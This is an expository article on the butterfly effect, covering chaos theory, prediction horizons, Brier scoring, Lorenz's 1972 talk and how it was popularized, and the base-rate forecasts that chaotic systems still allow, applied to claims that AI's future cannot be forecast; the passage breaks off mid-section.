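# The butterfly effect in arguments that the future of AI cannot be forecast

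## Chaos, prediction horizons and kinds of forecast

The butterfly effect is the popular name for sensitive dependence, in which two almost identical starting states of a system lead in time to very different ones. The name goes back to a 1972 talk in which the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People have since applied the idea well beyond the weather. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues of political forecasts up to 25 years ahead, mentions writers who conclude from it that long-range forecasting is flatly impossible.

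Two arguments of this kind appear in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people argue that AI development is chaotic, so nobody can forecast anything about it. Others make forecasts but argue that nobody can fairly score them, because some small accident might have changed the outcome. The strength of either argument depends on what exactly chaos makes unpredictable and on the kind of forecast.

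### What makes a system chaotic

A chaotic system follows fixed rules by which its current state determines every later state. It may look random, but *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) stresses that only one thing can happen next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) also requires that the system show sensitive dependence and that its rules be nonlinear, meaning that a change in the input need not produce a proportional change in the output. A system's trajectory is the exact sequence of states it passes through.

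Lorenz discovered sensitive dependence by accident. He was running a simplified weather model with twelve variables on an early computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from an old printout, which showed only three decimal places, though the computer had calculated with more. The new run matched the old one at first, but then the differences doubled roughly every four days of simulated weather. Sometime in the second month, the two runs stopped resembling each other.

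Anyone with a pocket calculator can do something similar. Take a number x between 0 and 1, work out 4x(1 − x), feed the answer back in, and repeat. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map, and Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, treats it as a model case of chaos. Here are two trajectories that start one ten-thousandth apart:

| Step | Start at 0.2000 | Start at 0.2001 | Gap |
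|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

By step 13, one number is almost zero and the other is near three quarters. The rule is one line long and the arithmetic is exact, so the difference between them can't come from complexity or chance.

Growing errors alone do not make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a number that grows by 10% at every step. Two such numbers drift apart exponentially, but the gap between them stays the same in percentage terms, and anyone who knows the growth rate can still forecast either one. Much of what people forecast about AI is compounding growth of this kind. In a chaotic system, trajectories stay within a limited range and keep folding back over one another, and a tiny gap grows until it is about as large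 as that range allows.

Strictly speaking, chaos is a property of mathematical models. Calling the atmosphere chaotic assumes that the model matches it closely enough, which is reasonable, but the same assumption is much bolder for an industry.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount δ, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some larger amount Δ. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially at an average rate λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent, so that after a time t the error is about δ multiplied by e^(λt). Set this equal to Δ, solve for the time, and the result is

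T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

which is the formula that Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a long review of the physics, take as their starting point. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Doubling takes a little less, about 0.69 of a Lyapunov time.

For the logistic map, λ is ln 2 per step, so errors double at each step on average. With a starting error of 0.0001 and a tolerable error of 0.1, the formula gives just under ten steps, and the gap in the table passes 0.1 at step ten. The match is partly luck, since the gap grows unevenly and shrinks a little between steps eight and nine.

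The forecaster chooses Δ, but one value with special meaning is the typical difference between two states picked at random. Once the error is that large, the measurement of the starting state no longer helps, and a forecast of the exact state is no better than one from base rates, meaning how often each outcome happens over the long run. The prediction horizon is the time at which the error reaches this size. In the logistic map, two random states differ by about 0.4 on average, which puts the horizon at around twelve steps. Werndl describes the same loss in terms of probability, saying that sufficiently old information about the system makes no outcome noticeably more or less likely. *Physics of complex systems* (2022) instead uses "prediction horizon" for the Lyapunov time itself, which doesn't take the size of the starting error into account.

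Because of the logarithm in the formula, a large cut in the starting error extends the prediction horizon only modestly. In the talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) put the doubling time for errors in the large-scale weather pattern at about three days, which makes the Lyapunov time a little over four days. If the tolerable error is 16 times the starting error, the error can double four times, which takes 12 days. If better instruments halve the starting error, the tolerable error is 32 times as large, which allows five doublings, or 15 days. Each further halving adds another three days, however good the instruments already are. To get from 12 days to 24, the forecaster must cut the starting error to a sixteenth of its original size, and to reach 36 days, to a 256th.

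Real systems do not follow the formula very closely, and Boffetta and colleagues call it too naive for any realistic system. It sometimes overestimates how far ahead forecasts can reach, because errors in the position of a single cloud grow much faster than errors in a whole storm system and spread to larger scales. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer 2024) works through an idealized case in which a weather model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the model's grid cells adds finer detail, but errors in that detail grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so even an endless series of halvings would extend the forecast to only 14 days. When Palmer wrote, it was not known whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property. If they do, there are forecast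 horizons that no improvement in measurement can extend.

The formula can also give a horizon that is far too short. Suppose a small asteroid moves chaotically between two planets. Because the three bodies pull on one another, they form one chaotic system, and the formula, applied mechanically, gives the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid. But the asteroid is so light that it hardly disturbs the planets, whose motion astronomers can forecast for a very long time. Similarly, small-scale convection in the atmosphere quickly becomes unpredictable, yet forecasters can predict the large-scale weather about ten days ahead. The horizon therefore depends on which quantity the forecaster wants to know. It also depends on the starting state, since λ is only an average. Palmer puts the typical limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks, though some situations stay predictable for longer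 and others for less.

### Point, probabilistic and aggregate forecasts

All of this concerns forecasts of a trajectory. People who forecast AI are often after something else.

A point forecast names one outcome, value or date. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. That pointed to the middle of 2026. (The remark comes up in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with the forecaster Dan Mayland.) MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of the seven, found with Claude,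 a model from the rival company Anthropic. Whether Hassabis was right depends on how much delay one allows, whether a competitor's success counts, and how one interprets "might", and a date alone doesn't settle any of these.

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large survey panel on the future of AI, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2030. The median answer was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. One superforecaster, Mayland, said 40%.

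The Riemann proof has not yet settled the question, because its resolution depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge released roughly 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, with no paper to explain them. The question therefore cannot resolve before late 2028. Mayland had spotted the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027 because of it.

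Forecasts of dates can also include probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the non-physical work in desk occupations at a comparable cost) would exist before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would turn this into a point forecast, omitting both the 26-year range between the 25% and 75% dates and the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

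An aggregate forecast predicts a total, an average or a frequency rather than a single event. In November 2026 the research company Gartner projected that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would reach $2.4 trillion in 2027, up 53% from 2026. Such a forecast doesn't require knowing which company will order which servers, and if one buyer delays, another may well buy early. A financial panic could still upset the total, since it would hit most buyers at once. Gartner's figure is a single number, which makes it a point forecast of an aggregate. It would have been a probabilistic forecast if Gartner had attached odds to a range of totals.

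### How to score a probability

A point forecast can be right or wrong. It is less obvious what it would mean for "20%" to be wrong, when both outcomes were allowed for. The usual answer is the Brier score. Write the stated probability as f, and the outcome as x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is

(f − x)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues give a simple case. Someone who puts 90% on an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. On the mathematics question, if it resolves as yes by 2030, the experts' 20.4% will score 0.63 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it resolves as no, the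 experts will do better, at 0.04 against 0.16.

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect their best score when they state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.30 for saying 100% to sound decisive, and 0.25 for saying 50% to sound careful.

A Brier score mixes two different skills. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 90%, about nine in ten should happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. To see the difference, imagine 100 questions of which 50 turn out yes. Anna says 50% on every one. Ben says 90% on half of them, of which 45 happen, and 10% on the other half, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna scores 0.25 and Ben 0.09, because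 Ben could tell the questions apart and Anna could not. The arithmetic behind this is

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

where uncertainty depends only on the base rate (here 0.25) and is the same for everybody who answers the same questions. Anna's resolution is zero and Ben's is 0.16. The reverse failure is possible as well. Someone who said 10% wherever Ben said 90%, and 90% wherever Ben said 10%, would have sorted the questions just as well as Ben did, with the labels the wrong way round, and would score a dismal 0.73.

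Comparing a forecaster's score with 0.25 can make them look better than they are when events are rare. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Only about 12% of the 25-year questions came out yes, so a person who knew only that base rate could have said 12% every time and scored roughly 0.1 on them. Across all the periods, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The groups were small (the 1997 round had 34 people, 11 of them specialists), so the exact figures deserve some caution. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 and 0.003. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from higher resolution (0.046 against 0.023), meaning that they were better at picking out the countries that would go on to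 test a bomb.

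## Lorenz's 1972 talk and what popular use made of it

Lorenz's 1972 talk fills about three printed pages. Most of it distinguishes weather forecasts that could be made from those that could not, a distinction that popular uses of the talk mostly leave out.

### From a rounded number to a butterfly

Lorenz built his twelve-variable weather model to compare two ways of forecasting. Most meteorologists of the 1950s predicted tomorrow's weather with a weighted sum of features of today's, while a newer school wanted to simulate the physics of the air. Motter and Campbell explain that Lorenz expected weather that never repeats itself to be the hardest test for the weighted sums, and he eventually got his model to produce some. James Gleick describes the later accident with the printout in *Chaos* (1987), the bestseller that popularized the field. By his account, the computer had .506127 in its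 memory and Lorenz typed in .506, a difference of about one part in four thousand. Gleick dates this to the winter of 1961, which seems too late because Lorenz had already briefly mentioned the rounding errors at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960.

He then looked for the simplest equations that behaved in the same way and arrived at three, which drastically simplified those for a fluid heated from below. He published them in March 1963 as "Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow". Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* quotes his conclusion about the weather: given how inaccurate and incomplete observations are, "precise very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent". This rules out precise forecasts but not other kinds. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2012), a lecture on how the idea spread, the French mathematician Ghys draws attention to another result in the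 same paper. Almost wherever Lorenz started his equations, they ended up tracing the same double loop, now called the Lorenz attractor, although the exact path depended on the starting state. Few people noticed the paper at the time, and after twelve years it had fewer than 20 citations.

Lorenz's example was a sea gull before it was a butterfly. In another paper of 1963, he recalled a meteorologist's remark that, if the theory were correct, one flap of a sea gull's wings would alter the course of the weather forever. Lorenz wrote that the matter was not settled but that the latest evidence seemed "to favor the gulls". *Sea gulls, butterflies, and grasshoppers* (Hilborn, 2004) traces how the gull became a butterfly. Lorenz was abroad in the autumn of 1972, so Philip Merilees, who was organizing the conference session, had to title Lorenz's talk. Merilees knew that the session would compete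 with many others for an audience. He thought a butterfly more appealing than a gull and liked the alliteration of butterfly with Brazil and tornado with Texas, though he later acknowledged that a sea gull in Senegal might have worked as well.

Accounts differ on where the butterfly came from. Douglas Lilly, a meteorologist who worked nearby, remembered suggesting it himself, and Joseph Smagorinsky had used one in a 1969 article that Merilees had read. As early as 1898, the physicist W. S. Franklin wrote that a grasshopper in Montana might turn a storm aside from Philadelphia to New York. Lorenz almost certainly did not switch to the butterfly after noticing the wing-like shape of his attractor, though this is a common story and Haghani (2025) tells it in *The butterfly effect*. Someone else made the switch, Lorenz's talk had no figures, and his 1963 plots show the attractor from angles at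 which it does not look much like a butterfly. Hilborn thinks that probably nobody drew the familiar view until after the mid-1970s.

### What Lorenz told his audience

Lorenz began by qualifying his title with two propositions, so as not to seem frivolous. The first was that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help produce a tornado, then so can all its earlier and later flaps, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of far more powerful creatures, including humans. The second was that if a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

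He then proposed more generally that, over the years, minuscule disturbances don't change how often tornadoes and other weather events occur, and at most change their order. Suppose two copies of the Earth differ by one butterfly. After enough time, a town in Texas might have a tornado on a certain Tuesday on one Earth and clear skies on the other, but over several centuries the town would have about the same number of tornadoes on both. The butterfly prevents an accurate point forecast for that Tuesday without changing the base rate of tornadoes. The proposal covers only minuscule disturbances, not something like a lasting change in the heat the Earth receives from the sun.

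Lorenz wanted to know whether butterflies could do even that much. Nobody can find out by experiment, because there is only one atmosphere, and anyone who disturbs it will never know what it would have done otherwise. A forecast of the undisturbed weather does not help, because whether forecasts are reliable is the point at issue. Lorenz therefore relied on computer simulations. He compared two runs from slightly different starting states and treated the difference between them as the error of a forecaster with perfect technique but imperfect observations. He called the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable overwhelming, but did not claim to have proved it.

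Lorenz listed four findings. The first was that errors in the large features of the weather double in three days. If this were the only difficulty, better observations might eventually allow good forecasts several weeks ahead. The second was that errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double within hours or less. This would not matter much on its own, since nobody ordinarily tries to forecast individual clouds. The third was that errors in the fine detail spread to the large features. After a day or so the large features contain sizable errors, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. Halving the error in the fine detail, which Lorenz thought a formidable task, would extend the range of forecasts by a few hours at most. He considered the third finding less firmly established than the first two, but it was his reason for doubting that anyone would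 forecast day-to-day weather two weeks or more ahead.

Lorenz's remaining finding was that weekly average temperatures and weekly total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than entire weather patterns. These are aggregate forecasts, and he listed them with his evidence for instability, apparently seeing no conflict between the two.

Lorenz also said that, whatever the theory might imply, a valid demonstration that some method generally gave good results two weeks ahead would be conclusive proof that such forecasts were possible. He knew of no such demonstration, and he warned that a few correct forecasts would prove nothing, because even pure guesses are sometimes right. People who doubt or defend forecasts about AI can apply the same test by looking at a method's track record.

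Lorenz left open whether a butterfly's flap in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. A flap affects only a small volume of air, and some of the methods meteorologists then used to study growing errors could not follow an error outward from a single spot. The influence might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, though nobody had confirmed this. Brazil and Texas also lie in opposite hemispheres. Tropical air behaves almost like a different fluid, and Lorenz thought an error might travel thousands of miles within the temperate zone but never cross the equator.

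Lorenz said that most of the forecast errors of his day came not from butterflies but from large features that observers had missed, gaps in the physics, and the approximations needed to turn the physics into a calculation. More observations and research could greatly reduce all of these. Merilees had organized the session around the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international effort to improve forecasting. Lorenz closed by saying, in effect, that the program's purpose was to produce the best forecasts the atmosphere allows, not exact ones.

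### Three claims with one name

National Geographic's *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* says that even experts disagree about what the butterfly effect means. People use the name for at least three claims, and the evidence for each is very different.

The most modest version of the butterfly effect is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 shares with the logistic map. It sets no final limit on forecasts. Palmer points out that in Lorenz's model a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like if the starting error is small enough.

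In a 1969 technical paper, Lorenz proposed a much stricter limit on prediction. He argued that in certain fluids that move on many scales at once, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two random states within a finite time, and that reducing the error cannot lengthen that time. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect because it is what Lorenz was informally describing in his 1972 talk. The three equations of 1963 cannot produce it because they do not describe how small eddies interact with large ones.

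Lorenz never made the folk claim that someone can pick out a small act as the cause of a large event, and his two opening propositions count heavily against it. If every flap of every butterfly contributes, singling one out is arbitrary, and without a second atmosphere for comparison nobody can check whether that flap made the tornado more or less likely. When Lorenz's friend Robert White heard about the effect, he immediately thought of controlling the weather with small, well-placed disturbances. But by Gleick's account, Lorenz compared this to reshuffling cards that somebody has already shuffled thoroughly. A person could certainly change the weather, just as one more shuffle changes the hand a player gets, but nobody could tell whether the result was an improvement.

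The folk claim is sometimes true of systems that are not chaotic. Ghys quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1876 gave the example of railway points: shift them slightly, and one train runs into another. Ghys adds the example of a rock at the top of a mountain. A nudge may decide which valley it ends up in, but the rock then rolls down and stops. Both cases have one delicate moment, and someone investigating afterwards has a fair chance of finding out what happened then. Gleick, discussing the old rhyme in which a kingdom is lost for want of a horseshoe nail, writes that everyone knows a chain of events can have one point of crisis, but that chaos means such points are everywhere. It is therefore especially hard to trace an outcome in a chaotic system to one small act.

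### How well established is the finite horizon?

Of the three claims, the real butterfly effect is the one that scientists still argue about. The reasoning behind it starts from the fact that turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and that small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long to turn over. Suppose that an error in eddies of one size needs about one turnover to spoil the eddies twice as wide. If the largest eddies take a time T to turn over, an error that begins in extremely small eddies will reach and spoil the largest after roughly

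T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) ≈ 2.7T

Starting the error in even smaller eddies adds more terms to the sum, but the total never exceeds 2.7T. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), Valadão, Aurell and colleagues credit this argument to Lilly, the meteorologist who remembered suggesting the butterfly.

They also derive a formula that shows how little better measurement helps. Let U be the typical speed of the largest eddies and δ the starting error in the measured wind speed. The prediction horizon is then roughly

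T × (1 − δ²/U²)

A starting error of 10% of U gives a horizon of 0.99T. Cutting the error to 1% extends the horizon to 0.9999T, a gain of about one percent. (This is a cruder estimate than 2.7T, but in both cases the horizon is close to the turnover time of the largest eddies.) Under the logarithmic formula for simple chaotic systems, each tenfold cut in the error would add 2.3 Lyapunov times.

The logarithmic formula does apply again to errors too small to matter even to the smallest eddies, where the fluid's internal friction smooths out the motion. In principle, then, a forecaster could still extend the forecast by shrinking the starting error further. But for a wind of 10 metres per second in a layer of air a kilometre deep, the figures that Valadão and colleagues give imply that reaching even one turnover time this way would require a starting error, as a fraction of the wind speed,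 smaller than a decimal point followed by 13,000 zeros and a one. The random motion of the air's molecules would swamp even errors much larger than that.

Simulations support the argument. Valadão and colleagues used a shell model, a simplified model of turbulence that has one variable for each eddy size and ignores position in space. They simulated two fluids, one a hundred times as viscous as the other. Once an error had outgrown the smallest eddies, it grew at the same rate in both fluids, matching the formula. They also started pairs of runs from identical states, with only the simulated molecular noise differing between them. The runs diverged at large scales within about the turnover time of the largest eddies.

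Palmer also describes evidence from a full weather model. Tobias Selz and George Craig ran an experiment in which they divided realistic starting errors by a thousand. In a physics-based model, errors at the smallest scales then grew rapidly and dominated the forecast, as Lorenz's account implies. The AI weather model Pangu showed no such growth. According to Palmer, Pangu could not learn how small-scale errors behave because its training data never contained any with room left to grow.

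No one has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, strictly have a finite forecast horizon. In 2024 Palmer linked this question to a Millennium Prize Problem, which asks whether smooth solutions of these equations always stay smooth. That problem has since been solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the motion can develop a singularity in finite time, or "blow up", the term used in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

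This settles the prize question but not Lorenz's. One starting state that leads to a breakdown is enough to show that a breakdown can occur, but Lorenz's claim concerns the growth of small errors in ordinary turbulence. As long as a flow remains smooth, its later states depend continuously on its starting state. The finite horizon for turbulent fluids therefore has good theoretical arguments and simulations behind it but no rigorous proof. All of this evidence depends on a cascade of ever smaller and faster eddies, so anyone who wants to apply the claim to an economy or an industry would first have to find something there that plays the same part.

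Scientists separately dispute whether a real butterfly in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. In *Butterfly effects*, a letter replying to Palmer's article, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argued that it could not, because friction between molecules wipes out so small a disturbance. Roger Pielke's answer to National Geographic was "a categorical NO". Palmer replied that their model was plausible but did not prove their claim, and that recent work on turbulence suggested large-scale winds may be sensitive even to the motions of single molecules.

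Valadão and colleagues have since tested a rough equivalent in their shell model by adding a tiny disturbance at a scale below that of the smallest eddies. The disturbance first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, as Pielke and colleagues would expect. It then grew exponentially and exceeded its original size. When the model included molecular noise, the disturbance shrank only until it was about as small as the noise, after which the two runs being compared drifted apart just as they would have without the disturbance. This suggests that Palmer is right about how sensitive the weather is, and that nobody could ever trace a tornado back to a butterfly, because the butterfly's effect would be indistinguishable from that of the molecules around it. The model has no geography, so it cannot show whether a disturbance in Brazil could affect Texas.

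### How the popular version spread

According to Hilborn, Lorenz never used the phrase "butterfly effect". Hilborn found it in a 1984 physics textbook and in Gleick's *Chaos*. The phrase is older, since the Oxford English Dictionary entry that Popik reproduces in *Does the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil set off a tornado in Texas?* includes a 1979 example from the *American Journal of Sociology*. But Gleick made it the title of his first chapter, and his book was a bestseller.

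Gleick's text is more careful than its reputation suggests, but it overstates some things. His prologue defines the butterfly effect as the notion that a butterfly in Peking "can transform storm systems next month in New York". This mentions one butterfly and one result, and leaves out all the other butterflies. He also writes that the world's best forecasts were speculative beyond two or three days and worthless beyond six or seven, and gives the butterfly effect as the reason. Lorenz had blamed the failings of 1972 forecasts mostly on poor observation and incomplete physics. Gleick says that Lorenz decided long-range weather forecasting "must be doomed" when he saw the two printouts diverge.

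Yet the same chapter contains much of what readers would need to correct this impression. Gleick says that Lorenz would have produced only very bad news if he had stopped at the butterfly effect, but that he went on to find "order masquerading as randomness". The chapter includes the remark about shuffled cards and Lorenz's observation that anyone can predict that next summer will be warmer than this winter, but that with the weather people take such predictions for granted and count only the part they can't predict. Gleick never claims that chaotic systems rule out every kind of forecast. But the chapter omits Lorenz's proposal that small disturbances leave the frequency of events unchanged. The order Gleick describes is mostly geometrical, the double loop of the attractor, and a reader could easily admire it without realizing that it has any use in forecasting.

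Later versions dropped the qualifications. *Understanding the Butterfly Effect* (American Scientist, 2017) recounts a scene from the 1990 film *Havana* in which a gambler played by Robert Redford says that a butterfly over a flower in China can cause a hurricane in the Caribbean. *The Butterfly Tempest Weather Bulletin*, a collection of such lines, quotes a popular science book in which a butterfly in Tokyo may cause a hurricane in Brazil a month later. Its influence would have to cross the equator, which Lorenz had doubted was possible. In Steven Spielberg's film *Jurassic Park*, Jeff Goldblum plays a self-described "chaotician" who tries to explain unpredictability to Laura Dern's character. Ghys considers this explanation more scientifically accurate than most versions but thinks it still misses the main point.

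The self-help writer Andy Andrews took the idea furthest from its origin in his book *The Butterfly Effect*, which promises to show how a reader's everyday actions can make a difference for generations. This version of the folk claim is encouraging only if readers forget that a flap is as likely to prevent a tornado as to set one off. The personal version remains the standard one. When Valadão and colleagues asked a couple of AI chatbots in 2026 to explain the butterfly effect in simple terms, the answers included the example of a person who leaves home two minutes late, misses a bus, meets someone new and ends up with a different career.

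Ghys thinks Lorenz's real message was the one about frequencies: a statistical description of a chaotic system can be insensitive to its starting state, even though each individual trajectory is extremely sensitive to it. This is harder to explain than the idea that small causes have large effects, so only the simpler idea reached the public. It also suited the times, because people took it to mean that each of them could change the world and saw it as a sign of individual freedom. Ghys finds this popular version disappointing as science, since everyone already knew that the future is hard to predict, and a theory that added nothing to this would hardly deserve the name. Mouchet (2016), in *Variations on chaos in physics*, agrees that people often forget the statistical part, and suspects that some are drawn to chaos because they partly hope to see science lose its power to predict.

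The frequency claim is Lorenz's own summary of the two propositions he opened with, and he states it clearly. Calling it the "real message" is arguably a little strong, since he gave the frequencies one sentence and the weekly averages another, and most of the talk is about how errors grow. But even writers who set out to correct the popular version tend to leave the claim out. American Scientist says that Lorenz meant the opposite of the line in *Havana*, and then explains that opposite as the unpredictability of outcomes. Haghani clears up several misconceptions and describes how meteorologists turn many model runs into probabilities, but does not mention that the long-run frequencies stay the same.

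People had overlooked the statistical half of the idea once before. In a popular book of 1908, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that a tenth of a degree more or less at some point could decide where a cyclone struck. He also argued there that when tiny differences in causes produce huge differences in effects, the effects should follow stable laws of chance. According to Ghys, none of Poincaré's contemporaries saw how important this argument was, and about seventy years passed before mathematicians rediscovered it and began to prove theorems about it.

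## Why chaotic systems still allow statistical forecasts

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is a simple example of what these theorems describe. Errors in it double at each step on average, so a starting error of one in a million makes the point forecast useless after about 20 steps.

Suppose the forecaster instead wants to know how often the number will be above 0.9. From almost any starting value, a long enough run of the map will be above 0.9 on about 20.5% of steps. Two trajectories will share this figure even if they have nothing in common step by step.

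### The same shares from almost any start

The 20.5% comes from a curve that describes how the map divides its time over the range from 0 to 1. The height of the curve at x is

1/(π√(x(1 − x)))

which is large near both ends and small in the middle. The number spends 20.5% of its time in the top tenth of the range, another 20.5% in the bottom tenth, and only 6.4% in the tenth around the middle.

The formula is easier to understand if x is written as the square of the sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Each step of the map then doubles the angle and, if the result is more than 90 degrees, subtracts it from 180. For example, an angle of 50 degrees doubles to 100, which becomes 80. Repeating this spreads the angles evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. x is above 0.9 when the angle is above 71.6 degrees, a range that covers 18.4 of the 90 degrees, so x is above 0.9 for 20.5% of the time.

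Mathematicians call such a curve an invariant distribution, because the rule leaves it unchanged. If you apply the rule once to each of a million numbers that follow the curve, nearly every number changes, but their histogram looks the same.

Not every invariant distribution is useful for forecasting. A trajectory that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, so "always 0.75" is also an invariant distribution, but it doesn't describe trajectories that start at randomly chosen points. Werndl therefore singles out the distribution that almost all trajectories approach in the long run. "Almost all" means that the chance of randomly picking an exceptional start like 0.75 is zero, even though there are infinitely many of them.

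Mathematicians have proved that a distribution of this kind exists for Lorenz's three equations of 1963 and for many other standard examples. For systems that researchers only suspect are chaotic, Werndl says that computer simulations generally support the existence of one. A system can have more than one. Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen proved in the 1970s that systems in one large class have a finite number of these distributions, and Ghys explains that almost every starting state leads to one of them. If a system has several, the forecaster must know the starting state well enough to tell which one applies.

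Poincaré's argument of 1908 shows why sensitive dependence should produce stable odds. Suppose that changing the cause by an inch changes the effect by a mile, and that a gambler wins if the effect comes to an even number of whole miles. Winning and losing causes then alternate inch by inch. If the cause could lie anywhere within a range of many inches, and no inch is much more likely than its neighbours, the gambler wins about half the time, almost regardless of the exact probability of each inch.

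Mouchet demonstrates this with a pendulum whose weight is a magnet. It swings over three identical magnets at the corners of a triangle until friction stops it near one of them. From most starting positions, nobody can predict which one. Making the starting conditions more precise by a factor as large as the ratio of the observable universe's size to a proton's would extend the reliable forecast by less than a minute. Yet the pendulum should stop near each magnet in about a third of releases. In a simulation of 100 releases from a grid of positions, it stopped near the three magnets 36, 36 and 28 times. With 250,000 releases, the counts were 83,125, 82,965 and 83,910.

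### What the base rate scores

At every step of the logistic map, a forecaster can give a 20.5% chance that the number will be above 0.9, without looking at the current number. This forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.163, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The penalty is (0.205 − 1)², or 0.632, when the number is above 0.9, and 0.205², or 0.042, the rest of the time.

Continuing to trust a single computed trajectory past the prediction horizon is much worse. The trajectory still gives a definite yes or no for every step, but its answers are now unrelated to the actual outcomes. Both are yes 20.5% of the time, so they disagree at 2 × 0.205 × 0.795 = 32.6% of steps. Each disagreement adds a full point to the total, which makes the average score 0.326. A forecaster who always said 50% would do better, with a score of 0.25.

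However, the base-rate forecast has zero resolution, because it gives the same odds for every step. A planner can use it to predict that about 205 of the next thousand steps will be above 0.9, but can say only that step 500 has about a one-in-five chance of being above 0.9.

### How a forecast fades into the base rate

Point forecasts work for the early steps, and only the base rate is left for the distant ones. For the steps in between, a forecaster can still give probabilities that depend on the starting state. A forecaster with an error of a millionth cannot distinguish between starts from 0.200000 to 0.200001, but can run the map from a large number of evenly spaced starts in that range. The share of runs above 0.9 at a given step is the forecaster's probability that the value will be above 0.9 at that step.

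| Step | Range of the runs | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9998 to 0.9999 | 100% |
| 18 | 0.23 to 0.54 | 0% |
| 19 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0% |
| 21 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 25% |
| 22 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 15% |
| 23 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 20% |
| 25 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 20.5% |

At each step up to 18, either all the runs are above 0.9 or none are. At step 20 the runs cover most of the range, so a point forecast is hopeless, but the forecaster can still be certain that the number is not above 0.9. From step 25 onwards, the probability that it is above 0.9 stays within one percentage point of the base rate. A different starting value would change the figures in the middle of the table but not the figure at the end.

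The runs spread out this way because the map is mixing. In a mixing system, any group of starting states, however closely packed, eventually spreads over the whole range in the proportions of the invariant distribution, much as a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water.

These probabilities are well calibrated at every step, but they lose resolution over time. Averaged over many starts, their Brier score rises from zero to 0.163 as their resolution falls from 0.163 to zero. The score never gets worse than that because the forecast settles at the base rate, which is itself a forecast.

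### What chaos adds, according to Werndl

Many people have said that chaotic systems are unpredictable in a way that other deterministic systems are not. Werndl set out to find what that way is. The proposed answer starts from the argument that mixing can serve as the definition of chaos. It implies sensitive dependence, and it correctly sorts the well-understood examples into chaotic and non-chaotic ones. Now let A be the fact that the system was in some region n steps ago, and let B be the event to be forecast. If the system is mixing, then

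P(B given A) − P(B) → 0 as n grows

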